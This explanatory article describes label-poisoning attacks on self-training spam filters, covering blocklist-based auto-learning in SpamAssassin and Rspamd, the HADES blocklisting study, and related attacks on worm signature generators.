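# Label poisoning through automatic labelling in spam filters

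## How do spam filters get labels without anyone reading the mail?

A spam filter sorts incoming email into unwanted mail (spam) and mail the recipient would want to see (ham). Many filters learn the difference from a large set of past messages that a person or an automatic process has labelled "spam" or "ham". The filter works out which words and other features go with each label. In a label poisoning attack, the attacker gets messages into this set under wrong or misleading labels, so that the filter learns errors and, in the worst case, starts to block legitimate mail.

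The attack is possible largely because many filters label messages with a rule instead of a human reader, and anyone who can predict the rule can predict the label. The rule is often based on who sent the message rather than what it contains.

### Why filters need so many labels

The classic learning filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It breaks each message into tokens (mostly words), counts how often each token has appeared in spam and in ham, and combines the counts into a probability that a new message is spam. If "mortgage" has appeared in 400 spam messages and 3 ham messages, its presence in a new message raises that probability. The classifier uses only these counts, not the meaning of "mortgage" or whether the recipient is buying a house, so its accuracy depends on how accurately the earlier messages were labelled.

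Spam that gets past a filter briefly annoys the recipient. A false positive, a legitimate message that the filter classifies as spam, can do more harm. The recipient may miss a job offer or leave an invoice unpaid, often without knowing that a message is missing. Operators therefore accept some spam to keep false positives rare.

Labels also go stale. Spammers rewrite messages that get blocked, and a filter that relies on last year's vocabulary misses the new versions. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for phishing, where the sender poses as somebody else. Filters that look for suspicious wording or abnormal headers work only as long as attackers produce those features, and language models now let attackers write mail without them. The paper proposes checking the sender's claimed identity against known facts, which depends less on what past phishing looked like.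 For an ordinary learning filter, it is easier to retrain often, sometimes with every message that arrives, but this requires a constant supply of fresh labels.

People cannot label mail nearly fast enough. For *HADES Attack*, a 2025 study of blocklists, Li, Lu and colleagues worked with Coremail, a Chinese email provider with more than 20,000 enterprise customers. They inspected the 190 million non-delivery reports ("bounces") that Coremail received over 15 months. A person judging one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through 2,880 a day. Keeping up would take about 145 such people with no days off, and this is only the mail that failed to arrive. Reading customers' mail is also a serious intrusion, whatever the purpose. Users can help by pressing a "report spam" button, but they press it for only a small part of their mail, and hardly anyone confirms that a message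 was wanted.

### Where the labels come from instead

The oldest way to label mail without anyone reading it is the blocklist ("blacklist" in older documents), a list of senders its maintainers consider abusive. An entry may be a server's IP address (its numerical internet address) or a domain name. If the sender is on the list, the filter can treat the message as spam without checking anything else.

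Much of the evidence behind blocklists comes from spamtraps, which are email addresses with no real user. The owner keeps the address out of public view, so nobody has a legitimate reason to write to it, and any mail it receives presumably comes from someone who collects or guesses addresses in bulk. Each message is evidence against the sending server and, if the owner keeps the text, also a labelled example of spam. Li and colleagues studied 29 blocklist providers and found that they rely heavily on spamtraps and similar concealed infrastructure. The label is inferred from the sender's behaviour, though, without anyone judging the words in the message.

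Hand-written scoring rules look at the words in a message. A developer writes a test, such as one for a subject line entirely in capitals, and assigns it points. The filter runs all its tests and adds up the points. A middling total leaves room for doubt, but a very high one means the message has failed many tests, so a learning component can use that total as a label. In this process, called auto-learning, the filter trains itself on messages that its own rules have scored as clearly spam or clearly ham.

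The last common source is another filter. A company that replaces its mail system can train the new filter on whatever the old one blocked. Mail servers can also share message fingerprints through services such as DCC and Pyzor, and SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, can use the results. Some blocklists also include data from other blocklists. According to a comment in SpamAssassin's rule file, Spamhaus, the most popular blocklist provider, runs an Exploits Block List that contains the data of a separate list called the CBL. When two sources agree about a sender, a filter that uses both may therefore be counting the same observation twice.

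### A blocklist lookup, step by step

Most mail servers that use a blocklist do not keep a copy of it. They query it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. A blocklist published in this way is a DNSBL. Li and colleagues lay out the exchange, which runs as follows for a sending server at the invented address 192.0.2.25 and a list published under the invented name "dnsbl.example":

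1. The sending server connects to the recipient's mail server. The recipient's server can now see the sender's IP address, but it has not yet received the content of any message.
2. The recipient's server reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives "25.2.0.192.dnsbl.example".
3. It asks the DNS for the address record of that name, exactly as if it were looking up a website.
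4. If the sender is on the list, the reply is an address, usually one beginning with 127. If the sender is not on the list, the reply is NXDOMAIN, the standard code for "no such name".
5. The recipient's server either refuses the message, in which case the sender gets a non-delivery report, or accepts it and passes it on.

For a list of domains, the server skips the reversal and simply puts the sender's domain in front of the list's name.

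The address in the reply is a code that can indicate why a sender is listed. In Spamhaus's combined list, 127.0.0.2 means a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 means a machine infected with malware. SpamAssassin's rule file has a separate test for each such code, and some of the reasons have little to do with spam. For SORBS, another blocklist, the tests cover servers that strangers can use as a relay, machines on dynamic addresses (the kind that home connections get), and senders who have demanded that SORBS never test them. Spamhaus also returns special codes when it refuses a query, for instance because the query came through an open resolver, a DNS server that anyone may use. A badly configured filter that took every reply as a listing would then treat every sender as a spammer.

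### Rejecting mail and labelling it are different things

A mail server can reject a message as soon as a DNS blocklist (DNSBL) lookup shows that its sender is listed. This is common on busy servers. Li and colleagues found DNSBLs in use at 53 of the 100 recipient domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers. Rejection is a blunt measure, but it carries little risk of mistraining a learning filter, because it usually happens before the server receives any text to train on. A wrongly listed sender has its mail rejected for as long as the listing lasts, but the filter's word counts don't change.

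The server can also accept the message and pass the blocklist result to the filter as evidence. The result then adds points to a score or serves directly as a training label, and the message's words enter the training data with that label. If the sender was listed by mistake, the filter wrongly learns to associate those words with spam. This error can persist after the listing is removed and affect people with no connection to the listed server.

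Many sites use blocklists both to reject mail on arrival and to score the mail they accept. Rejection does not remove every message from a listed source, because the receiving server normally checks only the machine connecting to it. Some of SpamAssassin's tests, including the one for Spamhaus's main list of spam sources, also check relays that handled the message earlier. Mail that a listed server sent through an unlisted forwarding service can therefore be accepted and still get blocklist points from SpamAssassin.

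### How SpamAssassin labels its own training data

Apache SpamAssassin is the best-documented case of auto-learning, since its manual and code are both public. Although the program is old, Liu and colleagues still used it as one of the baselines for their detector. It runs a long list of tests on each message, adds up the points, and by default marks the message as spam if the total reaches 5.0. One group of tests uses the output of a Bayes classifier, which is trained by auto-learning. Auto-learning is on by default.

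After the ordinary check, which produces the score used for delivery, SpamAssassin calculates a second score to decide about training. The second score leaves out any rule that has one of three flags. The flag "learn" marks the Bayes rules, which would otherwise let the classifier train on its own output. The flag "userconf" marks rules that come from a user's settings, such as a personal list of unwanted senders. Developers and administrators can put the third flag, "noautolearn", on any rule whose points they do not trust for training. The remaining rules get their points from a table meant for installations without a Bayes classifier, so the two scores will often differ even when the same rules apply.

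With the default settings of version 4.0, SpamAssassin trains on a message as spam if its second score is above 12.0, and as ham if it is below 0.1. It doesn't train on messages in between, so a message can score 8 and land in the spam folder without affecting the classifier.

For spam there is a further condition. At least 3 points must come from the message's header (the lines that record sender, route, subject and so on) and at least 3 from its body. This is why the manual gives 6 as the lowest threshold that works. A rule flagged "autolearn_force" lifts the condition: if such a rule matches, the points may come from anywhere, though the threshold still applies. The manual reserves this flag for rules that are extremely safe signs of spam. Some invented totals show how the defaults work out:

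| Header points | Body points | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 | Trains as spam |
| 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | No training: too few body points |
| 11.0 | 2.0, and an "autolearn_force" rule matches | 13.0 | Trains as spam |
| 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | No training: total too low |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Trains as ham |

The manual sets no header or body minimum for ham, so a message that triggers no rules can be labelled ham. SpamAssassin's rule file also includes DNS lookups of lists of certified or vouched-for senders. These rules are flagged "nice", meaning that they lower a message's score, which can help it qualify as ham. The label therefore means that the rules found nothing bad in a message or that a third party vouched for its sender, which is not quite the same as the recipient having wanted it.

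One more check takes the classifier's own score into account. In *learner indicated ham*, a 2014 thread on the mailing list of MIMEDefang, another mail-filtering program, a contributor explained that SpamAssassin tallies the Bayes points separately to guard against wildly divergent training. If the rules point to spam but the Bayes tests have scored the message below −1, auto-learning skips it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on what the classifier has already learned. A new classifier has no score to contradict a bad label, and one already trained on bad labels may produce a score that matches the next one.

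SpamAssassin also has a setting that restricts training to messages the classifier got wrong. It is off by default, so SpamAssassin normally also learns from messages the classifier had already got right.

### Do blocklist points count towards the label?

SpamAssassin's DNSBL tests count towards the 12.0 threshold for auto-learning because none of them carries the flags that would exclude them, "learn", "userconf" and "noautolearn". The rule file flags them as "net", which marks a test that needs the network.

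These rules probably also count towards the 3 points from the header, though this is not certain for version 4.0. The rule file declares each of them with the keyword "header", and the contributor to the MIMEDefang thread wrote of a minimum from "header/network rules", which would include them. However, SpamAssassin 3.4.0 sorted each rule's points into header points, body points, or neither, and points in the "neither" group still went into the total. The current configuration code has an internal category for blocklist lookups, separate from ordinary header tests, and the developers have since retired the functions that did the sorting, so the keyword alone does not show how 4.0 counts these rules. An administrator who wants to be certain can add the flag "autolearn_header", which forces a rule's points to count as header points.

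This uncertainty has a limited effect because the body minimum applies on either reading. None of the DNSBL tests in the file has "autolearn_force", so under the default rules a DNSBL listing can supply most of the 12 points but cannot produce a spam label by itself. The other 3 points must come from the body, which the sender writes.

### Rspamd, a filter with different safeguards

Rspamd, a newer open-source filter, also has a Bayes classifier that can train itself. Its standard configuration file includes sample auto-learning settings, which the administrator has to activate. With these settings, Rspamd learns a message as spam if it scores 6.0 or more and as ham if it scores −0.5 or less. SpamAssassin uses a different scoring scale, so 6.0 is not simply half as strict as its 12.0. Rspamd would not learn from a message with no points either way, which SpamAssassin would learn as ham.

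Rspamd's documentation describes no equivalent of the minimum from header and body, and nothing in it rules out a spam label based only on the sender's reputation. Rspamd does stop learning a class that has received more than about 1.11 times as many training messages as the other, until the other catches up. With 1,000 ham messages learned, spam training would pause at around 1,111. This limits how far a flood of one kind of mail can bias the classifier, but wrong labels count towards the ratio in the same way as right ones. Rspamd also waits for at least 200 training messages of each class before the classifier gives any verdict.

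The two filters differ most in how they use the classifier's existing verdict. Rspamd decides whether to train on a message after all its tests have run, including the Bayes test, and it does not learn a message as spam if the classifier has already marked it as spam. Training therefore concentrates on messages that the rules marked as spam and the classifier did not. SpamAssassin's backstop excludes the most extreme of these disagreements. In Rspamd, a strong ham verdict from the classifier presumably lowers the total score, which gives some protection, but a message that still clears the threshold is learned as spam. Training on these disagreements is efficient if the rules are right, because the classifier learns most from its own mistakes, but it is also where a false label does the most harm if the rules are wrong.

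An administrator may also be running auto-learning without having chosen it. Mailu, a ready-made bundle of mail server software, includes Rspamd. Daigniere's *Merge #2448* turned on auto-learning in Mailu with the sample's exact values, because without it the classifier did not have enough ham to be usable.

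## What can someone who controls a listed sender teach the filter?

Someone who controls a listed sender can teach the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. The label depends mostly on who sent the message, but the filter learns from the message's content, which the sender chooses.

The filter labels a message "spam" or "ham", or leaves it unlabelled, based on the sender and the results of any other heuristics (rules of thumb) it applies. The classifier then trains on the message's text, counting every word towards that label. If a listed sender is enough to get a message labelled "spam" whatever the other results are, an attacker who controls that sender can train the classifier to associate any words with spam. A message that reads "agenda for Thursday's budget meeting" adds one to the spam counts of "agenda", "budget" and "meeting", and those counts then affect everybody's mail.

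The damage occurs because the filter applies a judgement about the sender to the words in the sender's mail. A filter that learned only about senders would not have this problem, because it could learn from a listed sender's mail only that the sender is bad.

In real filters h usually depends on x to some extent, so the attacker can only use texts that keep L at "spam". That still leaves an enormous range of texts, because the heuristics check for a few particular things while the classifier learns from the whole text.

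### The contamination assumption

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied this kind of attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that relies entirely on learning. They imagined an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, perhaps once a week. Under their contamination assumption, the attacker can send messages that the victim will use for training. The attacker can write any message body but does not control the headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam.

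They give several reasons to think this is realistic. A victim who retrains on all incoming mail will include whatever the attacker sends. A victim who labels mail by hand will label the attack messages as spam, because they are spam. Even a victim who retrains only on the filter's mistakes may be exposed, since the attacker might write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

A list-based label satisfies much of this automatically. Anyone who sends email can write any body. The label is "spam" while the sender is listed, unless the other heuristics overrule it. The restriction on headers barely hinders the attacker, because the receiving server recognises a listed sender by the IP address, which it sees for itself, and an attacker who wants the spam label has no reason to hide that address.

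A listing does not guarantee that the message ends up in the training data. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the main obstacle to such an attack, though they think attackers can often overcome it because many filters train on all available mail.

A list-based label gives the attacker more freedom in one respect than Nelson and colleagues assumed. An attack message has to look like spam if a person labels it, but it can be a plausible business letter if a list does. Barreno and colleagues also assume that the learner can get the true labels of its training data, for example from manual classification. They suggest it may be safe to suppose that the attacker cannot choose the label when people label the data carefully by hand, but labelling by sender removes that protection.

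### A worked example with SpamAssassin's rules

Suppose that an attacker's server is on several blocklists and that these listings are together worth 9 points in SpamAssassin's training score. Suppose also that they count as header points. The attacker sends two messages, both about a late delivery and an unpaid invoice:

| Message | Header points | Body points | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
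| Ordinary text only | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | Not learned |
| Same text plus a suspicious passage | 9.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | Learned as spam |

The first message fails both tests because its total is below the 12.0 threshold and it has none of the 3 body points that SpamAssassin requires. The second message passes both, so SpamAssassin trains on the whole message, including ordinary words such as "delivery" and "invoice", although the body points came only from the suspicious passage.

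The body minimum therefore forces the attacker to include something that the rules count towards spam, but it doesn't limit what else the message contains. SpamAssassin's other safeguard may be more effective. It skips a message if the Bayes tests have scored it below −1, which is likely when the message consists largely of the recipient's everyday vocabulary. So a well-trained filter would skip some of the most damaging messages, but a new filter, or one whose word counts the attacker has already shifted, would not.

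With Rspamd's sample auto-learning settings, a listing worth 6 points or more could be enough to get the first message learned as spam unchanged, if nothing in the message lowered the score.

### Conditions for the attack

Control of a listed server isn't sufficient. Several other things have to hold:

- The receiving server accepts the message instead of rejecting it because of the listing.
- The filter trains on the message, either straight away through auto-learning or later from a stored collection.
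- The sender is on the list when the filter assigns the label. Auto-learning assigns it on arrival. A system that stores mail and looks up the senders at its weekly retraining might find that the listing has expired.
- Enough messages get into the training data to change the word counts. Limits on how much mail a server accepts from one source work against this, as does Rspamd's pause in spam training when spam gets too far ahead of ham. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from sending the same message a thousand times, but an exact comparison does not catch a thousand different messages.

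The first condition conflicts with the need for a high score. A sender who appears on more lists gets more points towards the spam label, but more servers will also refuse their mail outright. The attack therefore mainly threatens sites that use at least some lists for scoring instead of rejection, or that receive a listed server's mail through an unlisted forwarder.

Nelson and colleagues did not test volume limits or duplicate removal. They also set aside the possibility that a user might inspect the training data and remove attack messages. They say their attacks could be adjusted to get around checks on message size or word distribution, but they chose not to pursue that arms race.

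### What the attacker would write, and why

Nelson and colleagues describe two goals an attacker may have, which call for different message texts. The first is to get the victim to see advertisements. If the filter blocks a lot of legitimate mail, the victim will either switch it off or keep searching the spam folder for lost messages, and will see more spam either way. The attacker can cause this with a dictionary attack, sending messages that contain very many ordinary words so that false positives rise across all mail.

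The other goal is to stop particular messages from arriving. A company competing for a contract might want to block its rivals' bids. In a focused attack, it would send messages containing the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees. Bids may follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to guess. Barreno and colleagues also describe a business owner who wants to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email.

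The two attacks turn out to be extremes of the same calculation. Let a be the set of words in the attack message, and m the set of words in the next legitimate message. The attacker does not know m exactly but has some idea of it, which Nelson and colleagues represent as a distribution p giving the probability that each word appears. If I<sub>a</sub>(m) is the spam score of m after the filter has trained on a, the attacker wants to find

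max<sub>a</sub> E<sub>m∼p</sub>[I<sub>a</sub>(m)],

the attack message that gives the next legitimate message the highest expected spam score. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack does not change the scores of other words, and raising one word's score never lowers the score of a message. Adding words therefore never hurts the attacker. Someone who knows nothing about m should include every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. Someone who knows m exactly can get the same effect on it with just the words in m, in a much shorter message. Most attackers would be somewhere in between and might know, say, the jargon of the victim's profession.

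It is less clear how profitable this is. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, thought that tailoring an attack to one person's mail would probably succeed but would not be profitable for a spammer. They suggested that a spammer could target a whole profession, or use words typical of job offers, where a false positive would do the recipient serious harm. The incentive is different for a dishonest bidder, because a single missing message could win them a contract.

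The attacks also differ in how easily the victim notices them. Users will notice if a filter blocks half of their legitimate mail. If it blocks only one supplier's bid, the recipient may conclude that the supplier didn't bid. Barreno and colleagues point out more generally that users may abandon a system when they detect its failures, and that the risks can be even greater when the failures go undetected.

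### How it differs from other attacks on filters

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the filter as it is. An integrity attack gets spam through, and an availability attack gets legitimate mail blocked. An attack can also be targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate, though this axis is more of a spectrum. The combinations give eight classes. Their examples for email, leaving out the third axis, are roughly these:

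| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter to accept a coming spam campaign | Train the filter to block legitimate mail |
| Exploratory | Reword spam until the filter accepts it | Forge the victim's address on spam, so that bounces and angry replies flood the inbox |

Poisoning through a listed sender is a causative availability attack. The dictionary version is indiscriminate and the focused version is targeted.

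A listed sender is poorly suited to the causative integrity attack, which depends on messages being labelled ham. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the attack with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends a harmless message with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words cannot distinguish the two, so learning the harmless message as ham makes it more likely to let the pitch through. If the harmless message came from a listed server, it would be labelled spam, making the filter less likely to let the pitch through.

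Label poisoning is easy to confuse with the "good word" attack, in which a spammer adds innocent words to an advertisement to make it look legitimate. Both produce unwanted mail full of ordinary vocabulary. The good word attack is exploratory, meaning that the spammer wants a particular message to get past the existing filter, whereas a poisoner wants the filter to catch the message and learn from it. A good word attack may still poison the filter by accident if the filter catches the padded advertisement and trains on it as spam, because the added words then count against legitimate mail.

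Label flipping is another closely related attack. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) defines it as changing the labels of selected training samples, and puts the SpamBayes attacks in this category. They fit poorly because the attacker in those experiments never changes a label. Flipping the label of an existing message normally requires access to the stored training data, whereas an attacker who can predict the labelling rule only has to send mail.

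Qiu contrasts label flipping with clean-label attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels and a human expert would consider them correct. A dictionary attack on a hand-labelled collection is close to a clean-label attack, because a person would agree that a message containing half the dictionary is spam. A plausible business letter from a listed server fits neither category, because the attacker has not altered its label but a person who read the letter might well disagree with that label.

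### Earlier versions in worm detection

Researchers had already found this weakness in systems for stopping worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. Network filters can block a worm by looking for its signature, a sequence of bytes that appears in its traffic. Writing a signature by hand took hours or longer, and a worm could infect much of the internet in that time, so researchers tried to generate signatures automatically.

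*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) describes one such system. It watches for outside machines that try and fail to connect to many internal addresses, as a worm does when it searches for victims. When a machine exceeds a set number of failures, Autograph labels it a scanner and stores all its successful connections in a "suspicious" pool. In the prototype, the label lasts 24 hours. Autograph then looks for byte sequences shared by many of the suspicious connections and proposes the most common ones as signatures.

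Autograph closely resembles a learning filter that uses blocklists. It labels traffic by the behaviour of its source and learns a signature from the content. A network filter can then use that signature to block matching traffic from any source. Kim and Karp chose the scanner test partly because it was clearly imperfect, to show that Autograph could produce good signatures even with crude labels.

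An attacker can exploit the same imperfection on purpose. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) coined the term "allergy attack" for manipulating a signature generator into blocking its own network's normal traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe how this works against Autograph. The attacking machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests for a resource. Autograph derives blocking rules from this traffic, and those rules also block real requests for the resource. In the email version, the attacker gets onto a blocklist instead of scanning the network, and sends ordinary text instead of imitation requests.

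Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that the obvious defence of checking each new signature against a collection of normal traffic, and discarding any that match, fails if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. According to their analysis and experiments with two later signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, their attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com. These systems learn differently from a Bayes spam filter, so the percentages are weak evidence about email. The results are still a reason for caution about the equivalent defence of checking what a spam filter has learned against a sample of known ham.

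Labelling by destination has a similar problem. Some signature generators treat everything sent to a honeynet, a group of decoy machines, as suspicious, much as a spamtrap operator treats all mail to the trap as spam. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues considered a worm that sends a fake attack to the same machine as each real one. Both end up in the suspicious pool, whether the system labels by source or by honeynet. The fake attacks are meant to prevent the system from producing useful signatures, rather than to make it block normal traffic. The designers of Polygraph, a signature generator, had reported that it could tolerate a pool containing 80% noise, but Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% was enough to defeat it if an attacker designed the noise.

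Better labels would stop the fakes. Newsome and colleagues point out that a defender can monitor a program while it processes suspicious traffic to see whether the traffic takes control of it. Email has no such test, because whether a message is spam depends on whether the recipient wanted it.

An attacker can mislead a learner even when every label is correct. In the correlated outlier attack, which Newsome and colleagues devised against Polygraph's Bayes learner, every sample in the suspicious pool can be malicious. The attacker picks features that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic and puts a random subset of them into each malicious sample. The learner then treats these features as signs of an attack. Legitimate traffic that contains all of them can score higher than the malicious samples, which contain only some. In that case no threshold can separate the two,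 and the operator must either block that kind of legitimate traffic or let the malicious samples through.

Let q be the share of legitimate samples in which each borrowed feature occurs, and r the share that contain the features the attack really needs. If the features are independent and q is smaller than β, the attack works when

(β/q)<sup>−(1−β)α</sup> ≤ r.

With 10 borrowed features, 30% of them in each malicious sample, and q at 5%, the left side is 6<sup>−7</sup>, so the attack works if the necessary features occur in at least one in about 280,000 legitimate samples.

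Newsome and colleagues also consider an attacker who can put harmless samples into the suspicious pool, which is closer to what a listed sender does. These samples can contain all the borrowed features and none of the incriminating ones. If they make up half the pool and the other numbers stay the same, the requirement falls to about one legitimate sample in 125 million. In this model, controlling mislabelled samples makes an already workable attack much easier.

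For spam, the borrowed features would be words that tend to appear together in some kinds of legitimate mail. Newsome and colleagues only sketched this application, and Nelson and colleagues later objected that several of Newsome and colleagues' assumptions do not fit SpamBayes. One is that the learner uses only features that indicate the malicious class, whereas SpamBayes also uses words that indicate ham.

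## Can an innocent sender be put on a blocklist?

An innocent sender can be put on a blocklist. Li and colleagues got their own harmless servers and domains listed by 14 blocklist providers, in some cases within minutes, by sending ordinary mail to the wrong addresses. They call this the HADES attack. If an attacker can do the same to somebody else's server, the victim's normal mail will reach other people's filters with a bad reputation, so the attacker does not need to own a listed server or write any poisoned text.

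### How many mail servers rely on blocklists

The harm from a wrong listing depends on how many servers use the list. Li and colleagues measured this from Coremail's bounces, since many servers include the blocklist's name when they reject a message. They collected the names of active blocklists from public websites and searched the 190 million bounces for them. Bounces from servers for 307,244 recipient domains included the name of at least one list, and 288,514 of these domains (94%) used Spamhaus. The paper's figure for Spamhaus is 90% because it is a share of all adoptions, which counts a domain that uses several lists once for each list.

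Of the 100 busiest recipient domains, 53 used blocklists, and all 53 used Spamhaus. Adoption was slightly lower among the busiest 1,000 domains (45%) and the busiest 10,000 (46%). More than 90% of the domains that used blocklists used only one, so they had no second list to check for mistakes against.

Some servers reject mail without naming a list, so these counts are a lower bound. The researchers therefore tested 15 popular mailbox services by sending them mail from a server on Spamhaus's list. Seven, including Outlook, Yahoo and iCloud, rejected more than 99% of the messages.

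These results are about rejected messages. A server that accepts a message and only adds points to its spam score sends no bounce, so the study cannot show how many sites use listings for scoring or training.

### Why a list can be wrong about a sender

Blocklist operators cannot see all email, so they need places that receive almost only spam, which Li and colleagues call capture servers. The most important kind is the spamtrap, an address with no real user. Two providers, Uceprotect and Junkemailfilter, also look for spammers in the mail that they filter for customers through relay servers. Some blocklists take reports from partners such as cloud companies.

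A capture server may catch a newly infected machine within minutes, and the operator can list the machine without anyone reading its mail. The assumption that only spammers write to traps works reasonably well when senders choose their own recipients, but a mail server sends messages to whatever addresses its users, or visitors to a website, enter.

An attacker can exploit this in three ways, all of which require knowing some of the capture addresses. Operators keep these addresses secret, but Li and colleagues found that outsiders could identify enough of them to manipulate 14 providers' blocklists. Messages sent to these addresses don't have to look like spam.

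- Someone with an account at a mail service or a company can write to a trap through its servers. The operator then blames the server, which also carries everyone else's mail.
- An outsider can enter a trap address in a website's newsletter or password-reset form, and the website's server will write to the trap. Many sites ask new subscribers to confirm their address, which helps, but Li and colleagues describe a way around this.
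- An attacker can write from an unrelated machine and forge the victim's domain as the sender. This threatens the domain but not the victim's IP address, and it works only if the list operator doesn't verify who sent the message.

### What happened in the field tests

Li and colleagues rented servers from Alibaba Cloud, which had agreed to the experiment, and used domains they controlled. They sent mail explaining the research to likely capture servers at a limited rate. Then they queried the blocklists to see when their servers appeared and disappeared. They did this three times, each time with a new IP address and domain, and averaged the results.

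It took between three minutes and 24 hours to get an IP address listed. For Spamhaus, three messages to a single trap domain were enough. Most listings then lasted between 7 and 30 days, as these examples show:

| List | Time until listed | Time until automatic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus, IP addresses | 3 minutes | 7 days |
| Spamhaus, domains | 6 hours | 14 days |
| Uceprotect | 1.5 hours | 7 days |
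| Brukalai | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Surriel | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Spamcop | 3 hours | 3 days, on and off |

Spamcop repeatedly removed and relisted the server over three days. S5h, another blocklist, did not remove the server automatically, so the researchers had to request its removal.

A domain's owner can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). Recipients can use both to detect forgeries. In a separate test, the researchers sent forged mail that failed both checks, and Spamhaus, Surbl and Junkemailfilter still listed the forged domains. These three blocklists also shorten each entry to the main registered domain, so mail forged to look like it came from one subdomain can harm the whole organisation.

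Blocklisting a domain can also take its website offline. Four registries, which together manage 51 top-level domains such as .xyz and .store, appear to delete many of the new domains that turn up on blocklists.

### Would this work on a large provider?

The researchers attacked only their own servers, because getting a third party listed would have disrupted real people's mail. Any claim that a few messages could get a large mail provider listed is therefore an inference.

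Blocklist operators can protect well-known servers by keeping an allowlist of senders they will not list. To estimate how many servers lack this protection, Li and colleagues checked 50,987 outgoing servers of popular domains from Coremail's logs against the blocklists every 12 hours for two months. They found 39,201 of them (76.88%) on at least one blocklist, and 8,826 (17.31%) on Spamhaus's. They reason that a server that has been on an operator's blocklist can't be on its allowlist, so an attacker could get the server blocklisted again.

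The 76.88% figure covers every blocklist, including some that few mail servers use, and a server listed by one operator may still be on another's allowlist. Because Spamhaus is so dominant, the 17.31% figure is a better guide to how many of these servers an attacker could get onto a widely used list. Neither figure is an error rate, since large providers have some customers who send spam and many of the listings may have been deserved.

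Unlike the test servers, an established server also has a long record of good mail, which an operator might weigh against a few messages to a trap. Li and colleagues answer that prominent servers end up on blocklists anyway, so a server's age probably matters little. This makes the attack plausible, but it doesn't show how many trap messages an attacker would need.

Large providers also have some protection, because a provider with thousands of outgoing servers loses little if one is blocklisted. But about half of the popular domains in the study had fewer than 20 outgoing servers. The researchers also judged that the usual sending limits at mailbox services would not stop an attacker.

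### When the victim's own mail becomes the poison

Li and colleagues measured rejected mail but did not retrain any filters, so the consequences for training are inferred from how filters label messages.

Suppose an attacker gets a supplier's mail server listed for a week. Some customers' servers will reject the supplier's mail, so their filters will learn nothing from it. Another customer's server accepts the mail and uses the listing as a training label, so its filter learns to classify the supplier's quotes, invoices and delivery notes as spam. When the listing expires, the filter may go on blocking the supplier because it associates the supplier's vocabulary with spam. It could also block mail from other firms in the same trade, which use many of the same words.

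The result is a focused attack that requires no guessing. In Nelson and colleagues' analysis, the ideal attack on a known message contains exactly the words of that message. The supplier's current mail comes close, since it shares its company name, signatures and product names with next month's mail. The messages are also genuine, so a search for strange messages, such as ones containing half a dictionary, would not find them.

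On the other hand, the attacker has little control over how much mail the sender sends. A supplier that writes to a customer five times a week adds five messages a week to that customer's training data, which may be too few to matter in a large collection. Shared servers and newsletter senders would contribute more.

The risk depends heavily on the filter's settings. SpamAssassin's minimum body score would probably keep out most of this mail, because an ordinary invoice is unlikely to reach it. Newsletters are more exposed because their promotional wording is more likely to match the body rules. Rspamd's sample settings include no such minimum.

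A system is most exposed when it labels mail as spam because the sender is on a blocklist, for instance when building a training set from stored mail. If it looks up senders at each weekly retraining, it will normally do so at least once during a seven-day listing. A system that instead labels mail on arrival will mislabel everything it accepts from the supplier that week.

### Wrong listings without an attacker

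Innocent senders also end up on blocklists by accident. On 6 February 2023, Coremail's customers sent 1,690 messages to Spamhaus's traps. That day, other servers rejected 476,108 Coremail messages because Coremail's outgoing servers were on Spamhaus's lists, about 25 times the daily average of 18,847. This is the study's best evidence that mail to traps can get an established provider listed, although it involved far more messages than the three that got a test server listed.

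The trap addresses that Coremail's customers wrote to most often over the 15 months were typing errors. Some traps use misspellings of popular mail domains, so a customer who mistypes a friend's address can hit one. According to *Help I hit a spam trap*, a guide from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG, many operators put such traps in a separate category because senders may have collected the addresses legitimately. Bots also add trap addresses to mailing lists through unsecured sign-up forms, according to *Spam traps*, a help page from Twilio, which sends mail for other businesses. The outsider's version of the HADES attack works the same way, though these bots may not be trying to get the sender listed.

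Trap operators can prevent some of these accidents. M3AAWG recommends leaving an abandoned address inactive for at least 12 months before turning it into a trap. In *Spamtraps*, the security company DomainTools advises new operators to watch a domain's incoming mail for a few weeks first. If a username receives mail that somebody may have asked for, the operator should discard everything sent to it.

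The cause of a listing is sometimes never found. In August 2025 Spamhaus listed the mailing-list server of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. Fields (2025), writing in the thread *FYI: NANOG Mailing List IPV4 hosts are in Spamhaus RBL*, said that the server handled only list mail and that the listing was gone by the next morning. He complained that people often click "report spam" when they should unsubscribe, but he didn't show that this had caused the listing. In the same thread, Rathbun (2025), who helps honest senders get their mail delivered, wrote that his clients were occasionally listed even when their subscribers had confirmed that they wanted the mail, and that Spamhaus normally resolved such cases quickly.

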